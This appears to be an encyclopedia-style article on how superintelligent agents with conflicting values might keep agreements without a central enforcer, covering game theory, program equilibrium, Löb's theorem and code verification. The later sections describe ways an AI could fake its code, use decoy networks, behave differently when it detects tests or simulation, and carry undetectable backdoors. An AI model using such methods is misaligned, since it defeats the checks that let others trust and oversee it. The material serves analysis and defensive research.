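# Merged utility functions and mutually verified agreements as substitutes for a central enforcer

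## Why groups with different values are thought to need an enforcer

Merged utility functions and mutually verified agreements are proposals for keeping the peace among powerful artificial agents without any authority above them. They come mostly from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, and from online discussions of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). In the hypothetical setting, several groups of people hold different values that no amount of evidence, argument or reflection would ever bring together. The groups have divided the world's resources among themselves, and each relies on a superintelligent system, one whose abilities far exceed those of any human in nearly every field, to act for it and control its share. This system is called the *group's agent*.

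The standard remedy in political thought for parties who will never agree is a *guardian*, a power above them that watches them, judges breaches and can force compliance. A state does this for its citizens. If superintelligent agents together held all the world's force, they would have no guardian unless they made one.

Groups with different values face two separate problems. *Bargaining* means choosing which agreement to adopt. Sensible bargainers consider only *Pareto-optimal* outcomes, where no party can do better unless another does worse, but there are usually many of these and the parties rank them differently. *Enforcement* means making sure the parties carry out the agreement, and the case for a central enforcer rests mainly on this problem. Two children who want the same toy have a bargaining problem. Employees who would all be better off if nobody shirked have an enforcement problem,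 because they already know which agreement they want but have no way to hold each other to it. Weak enforcement also reduces the number of workable agreements, because a party that expects the others to cheat will reject terms it would otherwise accept.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma and the sword

The standard model of an enforcement problem is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two agents, A and B, have agreed to leave each other's resources alone. Each can cooperate by keeping the agreement or defect by breaking it. An agent's *utility function* assigns each outcome a number, its utility, and the agent tries to maximize the expected value of that number. Each cell in the table below gives A's utility first and B's second.

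| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| A defects | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 0 by defecting and −1 by cooperating. A therefore gets one unit more by defecting whatever B does, and the same holds for B. Both defect and get 0, although both would prefer the 2 they would get if both cooperated. Talking beforehand does not help, because a promise to cooperate does not change the payoffs.

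A guardian can change these incentives by fining defectors. Suppose it catches a defector with probability *q*, wrongly convicts a cooperator with probability *e*, and fines anyone it convicts *f*. Defecting still gains 1, but it raises the expected fine by (*q* − *e*)*f*, so both agents cooperate when (*q* − *e*)*f* > 1. A guardian that catches half of all defectors and wrongly convicts one cooperator in ten has to set the fine above 2.5. If it convicts cooperators as often as defectors, no fine is large enough, so a guardian needs information about who defected as well as the power to punish.

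The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes gave the classical argument that peace needs such a power in *Leviathan* (1651), writing that "Covenants, without the sword, are but words". He acknowledged that bees and ants live together without government, but argued that their private good is the same as the common good, so each serves the whole by following its own inclination. People's interests diverge, so their agreement is artificial and they need "a common power to keep them in awe" if it is to last. Groups whose values permanently differ are clearly like people in this respect. Hobbes also doubted that a small alliance could provide security, because a slight addition to either side would be enough to decide the victory, which encourages attack. A world with a handful of superintelligent agents would be a case of small numbers.

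Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, challenged the idea that enforcement has to come from a central authority. They pointed to fisheries, grazing land, irrigation systems and other shared resources whose users often make credible commitments without any outside authority. They also ran experiments that compared communication alone, mutual sanctions alone, and the two together. In an earlier version of the paper, they observed that fishers, irrigators and herders monitor one another and punish those who break their commitments. This is good evidence against the strong reading of Hobbes, on which promises among equals are worthless, but it doesn't show that groups can do without monitoring and punishment.

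It also relies on the users meeting again. A herder who cheats this summer will need his neighbours next summer. With the payoffs above, suppose that the two agents play repeatedly and each threatens to defect forever after a single betrayal. A cheat earns 3 once and nothing afterwards, while an honest agent earns 2 every round, so cooperation holds as long as each values the next round at least a third as much as the present one. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) describes a case where repetition doesn't help. Two gunslingers would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer living in peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff they may not get that peace, because the one who trusts wrongly may be dead and unable to retaliate. Superintelligent agents would resemble the gunslingers if one of them could eliminate another in a single move, and the herders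 if not.

### Why rational parties fight

Fearon's article is about states, but its argument applies to any rational parties who lose something by fighting. It begins with the puzzle of why such parties ever fight. Suppose A and B dispute something worth 1 to each of them. If they fight, A wins it all with probability *p*, and they lose *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> respectively in the war. War is worth *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to A and 1 − *p* − *c*<sub>B</sub> to B, so any peaceful division that gives A a share between *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub> leaves both better off than fighting. In Fearon's illustration, two parties are dividing $100, and each can pay $20 for an even chance of taking it all. Fighting is worth $30 to each, so both gain from any split that gives each at least $31.

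Such a range always exists if the stake is divisible and the parties do not enjoy risk. Fearon therefore rejects the familiar explanation that wars happen because nothing prevents them. Even without an enforcer, both sides could do better by settling than by fighting. An adequate explanation has to identify what keeps them from settling, and he finds three candidates.

Private information is one reason groups with different values are thought to need an enforcer. Each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other does not, and has a reason to exaggerate both to get better terms. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at even. Japan could not easily correct the Russians, because they had no reason to believe bare assurances about the quality of the Japanese army,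 and explaining how Japan planned to win might have spoiled the plan. Superintelligent agents might assess each other far better than those governments did, but they might also be far better at deception, and it is not obvious which ability would grow faster.

Commitment problems are more troublesome here, because they persist even when both sides have full information. One kind comes from the advantage of striking first. Suppose A wins with probability *p*<sub>f</sub> if it attacks first and *p*<sub>s</sub> if it defends. The divisions that neither side would fight to change now run only from *p*<sub>f</sub> − *c*<sub>A</sub> to *p*<sub>s</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub>, and none exist when *p*<sub>f</sub> − *p*<sub>s</sub> exceeds the sum of the two costs. If war costs each side 0.05 and a first strike raises A's chances from 0.4 to 0.6, at least one side gains by attacking under any division.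 Fearon thinks such cases are rare among states. The European powers of July 1914 had been at peace for years with the same weapons, and he concludes that first-strike advantages usually narrow the range of peaceful divisions without eliminating it. His judgement concerns armies and railways, and may not apply to software.

Shifts in power create the other kind of commitment problem that matters most here. Suppose the disputed resource yields 1 unit in every period, and both sides value each period at 0.9 of the one before, which makes the whole stream worth 10. A's chance of winning a war is 0.5 today and 0.9 from the next period on. War costs B 1 unit. If B attacks now, it can expect 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4. If B waits, A can offer at most today's whole yield, worth 1. After that A has no reason to offer anything, because a later war would be worth 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 0 to B. B therefore attacks. Both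 would have preferred an equal split for ever, worth 5 to each, but A cannot commit to honouring it once A is stronger. In general B attacks when δ*p*<sub>2</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub> > *c*<sub>B</sub>(1 − δ)², where δ is the weight on the next period and *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are A's chances now and later. Fearon stresses that B fears the peace it will have to accept once A has grown stronger more than it fears a future attack. Agents that improve at different speeds would face this problem continually.

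Fearon's last explanation for war is a stake that the parties cannot divide, such as a throne that only one prince can occupy. He finds it the least convincing of the three because parties can compensate the loser with money or concessions elsewhere, take turns, or draw lots, as Mafia families have done to allocate construction contracts. Powell (2006) went further and argued that indivisible stakes are a commitment problem rather than a separate explanation of war. A lottery would settle the dispute if the parties could trust the loser to accept the result.

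### A ten-sided die in place of a war

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about cooperation between AIs since the 2000s, gave an example of why an agreement may need an enforcer in the discussion under his post *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*. Two countries, A and B, both know that A would conquer B with probability 0.9 and that a war would cost each side $1 trillion. They could agree to roll a ten-sided die instead, with B surrendering on nine of the faces and keeping everything on the tenth. If both honor the result, each side saves $1 trillion. But without an enforcer, A can still attack if the tenth face comes up. A's overall probability of taking B is then 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, so agreeing to the die raises B's chance of losing everything from 90 to 99 percent.

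Dai puts no value on the prize. At $20 trillion to either side, the expected results in trillions of dollars are these.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| War at once | 17 | 1 |
| Die, and both accept the result | 18 | 2 |
| Die, and A attacks if it loses | 19.7 | 0.1 |

Both prefer an honest roll to war, but A does even better by planning to attack after a bad roll, and B can work this out. B compares 0.1 with 1 and chooses to fight. They go to war and lose $2 trillion between them, even though they agree on every probability and have found a deal that suits them both.

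Dai also considered a deal in which B surrenders with certainty and A compensates it for giving up its one-in-ten chance of winning. This also fails, because once A controls B, it can take back the payment along with everything else.

Some agreements would hold without an enforcer, even with the numbers in this example. If the two sides divide the prize so that A gets 90 percent and B gets 10 percent, A has 18 and would expect only 17 from attacking. This works only if the prize can be divided and owning most of it does not make A stronger. Resources such as computing power and energy probably fail the second condition, because their owner can turn them into military strength.

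### What a guardian does

A guardian that made the die roll binding would have to do more than own a large army. Hobbes's list of the rights of a sovereign is long, and includes control over which doctrines people may publish. For keeping agreements among a few powerful agents, five functions matter:

- monitoring, or finding out what each party is doing, including what it is secretly preparing to do;
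- judging, or deciding whether an act was a breach when the parties disagree about the facts or about the meaning of the terms;
- punishing, or imposing a cost that outweighs the gain from the breach;
- handling outsiders and newcomers, which covers defence against powers that never joined and terms for agents that appear later;
- amending the rules when circumstances arise that nobody foresaw.

These functions provide a test for any proposed substitute. A substitute removes the guardian only if no body with these powers remains once it is in place, regardless of what the body is called or who set it up. Hobbes's sovereign is still a guardian, even though the parties create it by an agreement in which they all confer their strength on one man or assembly and "reduce all their wills" to one. Herders who watch and punish each other directly have no such body.

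One reason to want a substitute for a central enforcer is that the enforcer could abuse its power. In Hobbes's scheme, the sovereign makes no covenant with its subjects, and if they accuse it of breaking one, there is no judge to settle the dispute, which "returns therefore to the sword again". An enforcer strong enough to restrain superintelligent agents could also rob them. There may also be no one to fill the role. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, imagined minds that agree to rewrite their own goals with the help of a trusted third party, and then asked who that third party could be when only two minds are left. He still came to think that AIs able to merge would have no reason to use laws to keep the peace among themselves.

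Three proposals try to fulfill that hope. In the first, the agents let each other read their programs, and each program decides whether to cooperate based on what it finds in the others. In the second, which is Dai's, the agents jointly build a new agent that pursues a weighted average of their utility functions, and they give it all their resources. In the third, the agents stay separate but bind themselves in advance, so that breaking the agreement would leave an agent worse off than keeping it, without anyone having to decide to punish the breach.

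## Agreements between programs that read each other's code

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each agent does better by defecting because neither agent's choice affects the other's. That changes if agents A and B delegate their decisions to programs that read each other's code before acting. B's program can then cooperate with some programs and defect against others, so A may lose more than it gains by submitting a program that defects.

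### The program game

A *program game* is based on an ordinary game such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, but each player submits a program instead of choosing an action. Each program takes the text of the other programs as input and returns an action, and the actions determine the payoffs as in the original game. A *program equilibrium* is a set of programs in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Here the players are the groups' agents, and an agent's program is whatever code governs its conduct under the agreement.

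According to *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014), the game theorist Ken Binmore considered in the 1980s what would happen if players modelled as computers exchanged their code before play, though he still thought cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma irrational. Preston McAfee (1984) and J. V. Howard (1988) each described a program that cooperates with a copy of itself and never cooperates with a defector. Ariel Rubinstein discussed such games in a 1998 book, and in 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium and proved general results about it.

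The definition assumes that each program receives the actual source code of the others, and that the program a player submits is the one that acts. These are strong assumptions about agents that control armies and factories, and everything in this section depends on them.

Two programs that always defect form a program equilibrium, because each ignores its input and so neither player can gain by submitting a different program. Letting programs read each other's code therefore adds good equilibria but does not rule out mutual defection.

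### Matching code

The simplest cooperative program, which Barasz and colleagues call CliqueBot, compares the other program's text with its own. It cooperates if the two are identical and defects otherwise. The comparison is easy to write because a program can contain instructions for reproducing its own text.

Suppose A and B both submit CliqueBot. The texts match, so both programs cooperate and each agent gets 2. If B submits any other program instead, the texts differ, A's program defects, and B gets at most 0. B therefore has no reason to switch, and by the same reasoning neither does A. Neither agent can get the payoff of 3 from the original game, because that would require defecting while CliqueBot cooperates, and CliqueBot cooperates only with copies of itself. The agreement holds without later punishment or any further interaction between the agents.

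The comparison is literal, so if B's programmers write the same rule but rename a variable or leave an extra blank line, both programs find a mismatch and defect. Each agent gets 0, although both sides meant to cooperate and wrote programs that behave alike. Barasz and colleagues compare a population of such programs to an all-out war between incompatible cliques. Each program could carry a list of acceptable texts, but then people have to work out in advance which programs belong on it and check that those programs would cooperate in return.

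For a few powerful agents that can talk beforehand, this fragility may be tolerable. They can agree on one file and each submit a copy, even if their values differ. However, they would have to do this again for every revision and every new member, and a copying error would have the same effect as a betrayal.

### Cooperation by proof

A more flexible program bases its choice on what the other program will do, however that program is written. Barasz and colleagues call one version FairBot. It searches for a formal proof that the other program will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. A formal proof is a chain of steps from fixed axioms that a computer can check. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, study a version called DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation", which stops searching after trying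 every proof of up to *k* characters.

Nobody can cheat such a program as long as its proof system proves only true statements, because if it finds a proof that the other program cooperates, the other program does cooperate. Both programs may defect, but this one never gets the −1 payoff.

The outcome is much less clear when two of these programs meet. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. The first therefore seems to have to prove that the second proves that the first proves, and so on without end. No proof of limited length could contain all that, so it seems that both searches should fail and both programs should defect. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty members, over several talks, what would happen. After five minutes of discussion in small groups, around 95 percent predicted defection.

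They were wrong, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. The notation □C means that C has a proof. Löb's theorem is that if a proof system can prove □C → C ("if C has a proof, then C is true"), it can also prove C. The theorem applies to the two programs as follows.

1. Let C be the statement that both programs cooperate. A proof of C contains what each program is looking for, namely a proof that the other one cooperates. So if C has a proof, both programs will find what they need and cooperate. Anyone can verify this by reading their code, so the system can prove □C → C.
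2. Construct a sentence Ψ that is equivalent to "if Ψ has a proof, then C", or □Ψ → C. A standard theorem of logic guarantees that such a sentence exists, much as a program can contain its own text.
3. Suppose Ψ has a proof. A computer can check that proof, so the statement □Ψ has a proof too. Since Ψ amounts to □Ψ → C, the two proofs together give a proof of C. Hence □Ψ → □C.
4. Steps 1 and 3 together give □Ψ → C.
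5. But Ψ is equivalent to exactly that statement, so the steps so far amount to a proof of Ψ.
6. Since Ψ has a proof, step 4 gives C. The system has now proved that both programs cooperate, each program finds the proof, and both do.

Steps 2 to 6 use nothing about the programs and would work for any statement that satisfies step 1. There is no endless regress, because Ψ refers to itself once instead of unrolling into a chain of proofs about proofs. The steps above leave out the limit on proof length. Critch published a version of the theorem for bounded proofs in 2019, and he and his colleagues use it to show that two copies of DUPOC cooperate whenever *k* is large enough. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) puts this framework into a form that a computer can check and extends it to programs that see each other only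 in part.

The programs settle on cooperation, though mutual defection looks just as consistent, because they act on proofs of cooperation. Critch and colleagues also consider a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other will defect. Two copies of this program defect against each other. If a proof that both defect existed, each would find it and defect, so Löb's theorem applies again and both do defect. Cooperating by default also makes the program easier to cheat. If it can only search proofs of up to ten characters, it cooperates even with a program that always defects, because no proof of the defection is that short. Critch and colleagues conclude that institutions that cooperate mainly because they do not understand each other well may stop cooperating if they become transparent without first changing their rules.

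Cooperation by proof works despite differences that would stop CliqueBot from cooperating. Two FairBots can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages and search for proofs in somewhat different formal systems. Programs can also cooperate this way without certainty. Critch and colleagues describe a variant that searches for a proof that the other program cooperates with probability at least *q* and, if it finds one, cooperates with probability *q*. The probability that two copies both cooperate is at least 2*q* − 1, which is 98 percent when *q* is 0.99.

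FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates unconditionally. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a serious flaw, since FairBot scores 2 when it could score 3 by defecting. Their remedy, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against one that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against the unconditional cooperator. This is an improvement within the game but a doubtful way to keep the peace, because PrudentBot exploits the one program that threatens nobody.

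Searching for a proof by trying every string of characters takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues point out that the programs can avoid most of this search by trying a known proof first, and both would then stop within a fraction of a second. Agents that had negotiated could hand over the proof along with the code. A harder problem is that the other program may be a large neural network about which nobody can prove much. DUPOC defects against any program that it cannot analyse within its limit, even one that would have cooperated.

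### Cooperation by simulation

A program can also find out what another would do by running it. The obvious design, which simulates the other program and copies whatever it does, fails against a copy of itself because each simulates the other endlessly and neither returns an answer.

In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld found a simple way to keep programs that simulate each other from running forever. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes and extends it. With a small probability ε, the program cooperates outright. Otherwise it simulates the other program and copies its action. When two such programs meet, each level of simulation has a chance ε of being the last, so the chance of getting past *n* levels shrinks as (1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup> and the process ends with probability 1. The average number of simulations is (1 − ε)/ε, or 19 when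 ε is 0.05. The simulation at the bottom cooperates outright, the one above it copies that, and so on up to the program that acts. Both agents therefore cooperate every time, without proving anything about each other.

The outright cooperation carries a small risk. Against a program that always defects, this one still cooperates with probability ε, so on average the defector gains 3ε and the cooperating program loses ε. If the opponent cooperates with probability *p*, the program cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)*p*. With the payoffs used here, an agent gains 3 when the other cooperates and loses 1 when it cooperates itself, so the opponent expects 3ε + (2 − 3ε)*p*. This rises with *p* as long as ε is below two thirds. With ε at 0.05, a defector gets 0.15 and a cooperator gets 2, so cooperation is an equilibrium by a wide margin. Where a single betrayal could be fatal, as with Fearon's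 gunslingers, the agents would want a much smaller ε, which takes more computing. At 0.001, the average rises to 999 simulations.

An opponent that can tell when it is being simulated is a more serious danger. It could cooperate in the simulation, then defect in reality and get a payoff of 3. The scheme therefore needs simulations that the simulated program cannot distinguish from reality, which is hard to achieve when that program is a superintelligent agent with sensors all over the world. An opponent can also cause problems by never halting, so Cooper and colleagues restrict which programs their results cover to exclude this.

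With three players, the simulations can multiply for ever. If each program simulates both of the others with probability 1 − ε, every simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average, which is more than one whenever ε is below a half. The programs could instead pick one opponent at random and simulate only that one, but Cooper and colleagues give an example in which this fails. Players 2 and 3 each choose between giving 3 to everybody, themselves included, and keeping 8 for themselves. Player 1 can take 3 from either of them and give it to the other, or do nothing. If players 2 and 3 both give and player 1 does nothing, everyone gets 6. If player 2 keeps the 8, it gets 11, and a fine from player 1 only reduces that to 8. Player 2 falls below 6 only if player 1 fines it and player 3 also stops giving, which leaves player 2 with 5.

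To punish player 2, player 3 must therefore do exactly what a cheater would do. If player 1 simulates only player 3 and sees it keep the 8, player 1 cannot tell whether player 3 is cheating or punishing player 2 for cheating, so it does not know whom to fine.

Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε. If the count is zero, it acts immediately. Otherwise it simulates every program, including itself, on shortened copies of the sequence, for which the count is lower, so the nested simulations must end. Together, the simulations form the history of an imaginary repeated game. All the programs see the same history, so Player 1 can look up who defected first. Without a shared sequence, simulation cannot sustain every agreement that code-matching can, though it still achieves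 full cooperation in this example. A public source of random numbers does not watch or punish anyone, but all the parties have to trust that nobody has rigged it.

### Which agreements such programs can sustain

Tennenholtz's main result identifies which payoffs a program equilibrium can produce. A player's *security level* is the highest payoff it can guarantee itself whatever the others do. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it is 0, since an agent that defects gets at least 0, and the other can hold it to 0 by defecting too. Tennenholtz proved that a set of payoffs can arise in a program equilibrium if and only if it gives every player at least its security level and the players could produce it with strategies that randomise independently. (With more than two players, each must instead get at least the lowest payoff to which the others can hold it. With two players, this equals the security level.)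 Game theorists call such a result a *folk theorem*, after a similar one about repeated games that circulated among them before anyone published it. Kalai, Kalai, Lehrer and Samet proved another in 2010, in a setting where the programs are deterministic but the players can randomise when choosing which program to submit.

The proof uses code-matching. The players write one program that assigns each of them a part. If everyone submits that program, each copy plays its player's part. If one player submits something different, the other programs hold that player to the lowest payoff they can force on it, which is no better for it than the agreement.

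The agreement does not have to be fair. Suppose the agreed text makes B always cooperate and makes A cooperate or defect with equal probability. The payoffs are (2, 2) half the time and (3, −1) the other half, so A expects 2.5 and B expects 0.5. B keeps to the deal despite knowing that A will defect half the time, because if B submits any other program, A's program defects and B gets at most 0. A cannot gain by switching either. More generally, if A defects with probability *x* while B cooperates, A expects 2 + *x* and B expects 2 − 3*x*. The theorem allows every value of *x* up to two thirds, where B expects 0. The same deals exist with the roles reversed.

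Programs that read each other's code can fix the problem with Wei Dai's ten-sided die, which failed because A would attack after a bad roll. Suppose both countries submit the same program, which first checks whether the other country's program is identical. If it is, the program rolls the die and accepts the result. If not, it goes to war at once. A program written to attack after a bad roll would fail this check and start the war before the roll. Both countries prefer an honest roll to that war, so neither submits a different program. The agreement holds without an enforcer, provided that A cannot replace its program after seeing the result.

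If the assumptions of the program game hold, it solves the enforcement problem almost completely. The programs can enforce any bargain that gives each party more than its security level, much as the joint successor that Dai proposed could. The bargaining problem remains and may get harder, because lopsided deals are now as enforceable as the equal one, which gives each party a reason to hold out for the deal it prefers.

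### Language models as players

For a long time nobody could play these games well in practice. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, describes a 2013 open tournament in which arbitrary programs received each other's source code. The three best entries ignored the code and played at random. Large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, have revived the subject because they can write and read programs.

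Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested how well language models understand programs they read. They took 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public library and asked each model whether a given strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. They ran the programs to get the correct answers. To keep the models from relying on helpful names and comments, they also removed the comments and disguised the class names, and in the hardest version they replaced every name with gibberish. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, scored 87.6 percent on the original programs and 84.2 percent on the hardest version. A smaller model, Mistral Small, improved from 40.2 to 79.7 percent on the original programs when it reasoned step by step. The models were less accurate on programs that use randomness.

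These scores are less impressive than they sound, because the question has only two possible answers and always giving the more common one would score at least 50 percent. The scores also come from 2025 models, and newer ones may well do better. But o4-mini misjudged about one in eight short programs, even though none of the programs had been written to deceive it. An agent risking all its resources on its reading of another agent would need to be far more accurate, and on much harder code.

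In their main experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had two agents, both running the model Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. Each agent saw its opponent's previous program and the history so far, then wrote a new program. That program received the opponent's current code as input and played ten rounds. Each match consisted of ten rewrites, and the researchers ran every pairing ten times. They told some agents only to maximise their score, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive where it helped. One game was the Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator when only one side defects. In the other, the players moved around a grid collecting coins, and taking a coin of the opponent's colour earned 1 point but took 2 from the opponent.

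The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents, and the cooperative ones lost only moderately to agents that set out to exploit them. The researchers also calculated which type would spread if the more successful types multiplied. In the coin game, the plain score-maximisers took over from every starting mix of types. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, populations of cooperators and populations of deceivers were both stable, so the outcome depended on the starting mix.

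This is weak evidence for program equilibrium. The agents met repeatedly, so they had the same ordinary reasons to cooperate as Ostrom's herders, and their behaviour suggests that these reasons explain most of their cooperation. Their programs analysed the opponent's code most in the first round and much less later. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler over time and settled on variants of tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, so it doesn't need access to anyone's code.

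In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had o4-mini write and refine programs in response to another agent's code. The agents quickly found the best outcome in three simple coordination games but performed erratically in a foraging task. Both agents received identical payoffs in the coordination games and shared the rewards in the foraging task, so neither could gain from betrayal and the experiments did not test enforcement.

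Glass's experiment comes closer to a single encounter between parties who can read each other. He wrote nine strategies in plain English, each up to about a page and a half long. In each round, a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, read the two players' strategies together, and one player then either split 60 units equally with the other or took them all. Each strategy played both roles against every strategy, including itself. Glass measured utility on a logarithmic scale, so each extra unit counts for less. Over both roles, two strategies that share get 6.87 each, two that take get 4.11 each, and one that takes from a sharer gets 7.55 and leaves the sharer 3.43. These payoffs are ordered as in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

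A strategy that shares if and only if the other would share with it scored highest, with 59.1 points. Always sharing earned 48.1, and always taking came last with 40.4. Two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, repeated the readings and agreed with the original decision in 79 and 78 of the 81 cases, respectively.

The winning strategy is FairBot in plain English, and it has the same problem when it plays against itself, since sharing and taking are both consistent with its rule. No theorem determines the outcome here. The language model chose sharing, which Glass describes as a feature of the arena, not of the strategy. The model also read both documents and carried out both sides' instructions, and neither side could dispute its reading or ignore its decision. It therefore did the judging that a guardian would otherwise do. Rival agents would each have to rely on their own reader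 or agree on one they all trusted.

Two of the strategies also failed to cooperate with each other, although both reward cooperation and punish exploitation. One refuses to share with anyone who is generous to exploiters, on the grounds that such generosity keeps exploitation profitable. The other protects the unconditionally generous and refuses to share with anyone who would take from them. Each could read what the other would do and why, and each still chose to take everything. Groups with permanently different values could easily disagree in this way about who deserves punishment, and reading each other's code would not resolve the disagreement.

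## Whether an agent can prove what it will do

The rules of a program game guarantee that each program receives the other's true code. Outside the game, agent A would have to convince agent B that the text it shows is its program, that this program runs on its machines and controls its resources, and that the program will keep the agreement. The phrase "reading each other's code" combines these claims, but each needs its own evidence. A could prove one and still cheat if another were false.

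### Faked code

A superintelligent agent that wanted to deceive another agent, B, could write a long, plausible program for peaceful behavior, present it as its own and hide the real one. B would not discover the fraud by reading the fake program, because nothing in it would be wrong.

Cryptography solves part of this problem. A can compute a short fingerprint of its program, called a hash, and publish it. Finding a different program with the same hash is practically impossible, so when A later reveals the program, B can confirm that A has not changed it since publishing the hash. This prevents A from adapting its program after seeing B's. But A could have published the hash of a program it does not actually run.

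Cryptographic proofs that a particular model was run are harder to evade. Suppose A's program is a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a huge set of numbers called weights. A publishes a fingerprint of the weights and, with each decision, a proof that the network with that fingerprint produced this output from this input. B can check the proof without seeing the weights or repeating the computation. Producing a proof takes far more computing than running the network, so large models require a great deal of it. The proofs also cover only the decisions that A submits. A could use a decoy network to make all its official decisions, with a valid proof for each, while another program gives orders to the factories.

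### Control of the resources

Hardware attestation is a way to check what software a machine is running. The manufacturer puts a secret signing key inside the processor. When the machine starts, the processor computes a fingerprint of the software it loads and signs the fingerprint with that key. B checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the program it has read. Manufacturers already sell data-centre processors with this feature.

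Anyone who extracts the key from one of these chips can sign false statements with it, and researchers with physical access to the hardware have extracted keys more than once. A has unlimited access to its own machines and much more skill than those researchers. B also has to trust the manufacturer. If A's own group makes the chips, the signature is weak evidence. If one independent company makes everybody's chips, it could forge a statement from any of the parties, so they would have to worry about that company as well as each other.

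Attestation also covers only the machine that signs. B needs to know that A has no second data centre running different instructions, and that A's weapons obey the program B has read. A signature can't prove that no other machines exist, so B would have to look for them, perhaps by counting chips and tracking electricity use. B would also have to keep checking, because A could replace its program a minute after an inspection. The problem then looks much like ordinary arms inspection.

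The agents could rebuild their programs while watching each other do it, so that they wouldn't have to authenticate the existing ones, but B would still have to find out what A kept elsewhere.

### Reading a neural network

Suppose A has settled both of these questions, so B holds the program that really controls A's resources. B still has to work out what that program will do. If it is a large neural network, this resembles predicting a person's decisions from a brain scan, because B has all the data but not the understanding to use it. B's position is a little better than that, since it can copy the network, run it on any input and record every step of the computation, which nobody can do with a brain. But a record of past computations does not show how the network will act in situations that have never arisen, which is what B wants to know.

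Much better methods exist for conventional software. In formal verification, a person writes an exact specification of what a program must do, and a computer checks a mathematical proof that the program meets it. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) reported that AI systems could prove that existing code met its specification in 96 percent of test cases, up from 68 percent a year earlier. When the AI had to write both the code and the proof, it succeeded in 82 percent of cases in the programming language Dafny, 44 percent in Rust and 27 percent in Lean. A checker of about 300 lines of code can verify the proof, so the person relying on the result does not have to read the proof or trust its author.

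These figures are about a year old. Duclaux and colleagues' work on programs that read each other is a more recent sign of progress in AI-written proofs. It includes about 159,000 lines of Lean, most of them written by language models over roughly two months. But the programs in those proofs are only a few lines long, and the researchers say the gap between these programs and large neural networks is one of the main obstacles to applying their results.

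Tegmark proposes to avoid the difficulty by not putting powerful neural networks in charge of anything. People would use the networks to discover algorithms and rewrite them as verified software, then deploy only the software. Agents A and B could each follow this plan by placing a small verified program between its neural network and its weapons. B would then need to understand only A's program. But the agents would also need a specification, and nobody knows how to write "leave B's resources alone" as a formal condition on what a program sends to factories and laboratories. A proof establishes only that the program meets the specification as written, so the program could still do anything the specification overlooks.

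### Tests and hidden triggers

B could also test A's program by running it in many invented situations to see whether it breaks the agreement. Duclaux and colleagues point out that A can then change the program's behaviour on any input outside the test set without B noticing. Like simulation, testing fails if the program can tell it is being tested. Some present AI systems already behave differently when they recognise an evaluation.

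An audit for hidden aims tries to find such behaviour before it matters. Its hardest case is a *backdoor*, a hidden condition that changes a program's behaviour only when a secret trigger appears. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that some backdoors are impossible to find in practice. Their first construction uses a digital signature, a mark that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check. The altered model changes its answer when its input contains a hidden valid signature. A tester who can only run the model would have to forge a signature to find an input on which it differs from the original.

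Their other construction hides a trigger even when the tester has the weights and the training data. It applies to certain learning methods that choose part of the model at random. The attacker uses the prescribed data and training algorithm, but replaces the random numbers with specially prepared ones that look random. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no feasible inspection can distinguish the result from an honest model. This is a proof of concept for particular kinds of classifier. It does not show that every neural network can hide a trigger this well, but it does show that complete access to a model's weights is not always enough to detect one.

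Later work has found some backdoors that are easier to recover and others that are not. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, studied attackers who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples. Such an attacker can install only a trigger rule that training can learn from those examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can learn the rule by running the same training procedure.

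Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights each. With a simple secret key, the attacker's and defender's success rose together as the number of examples grew. When the key was hard to learn, neither did better than chance.

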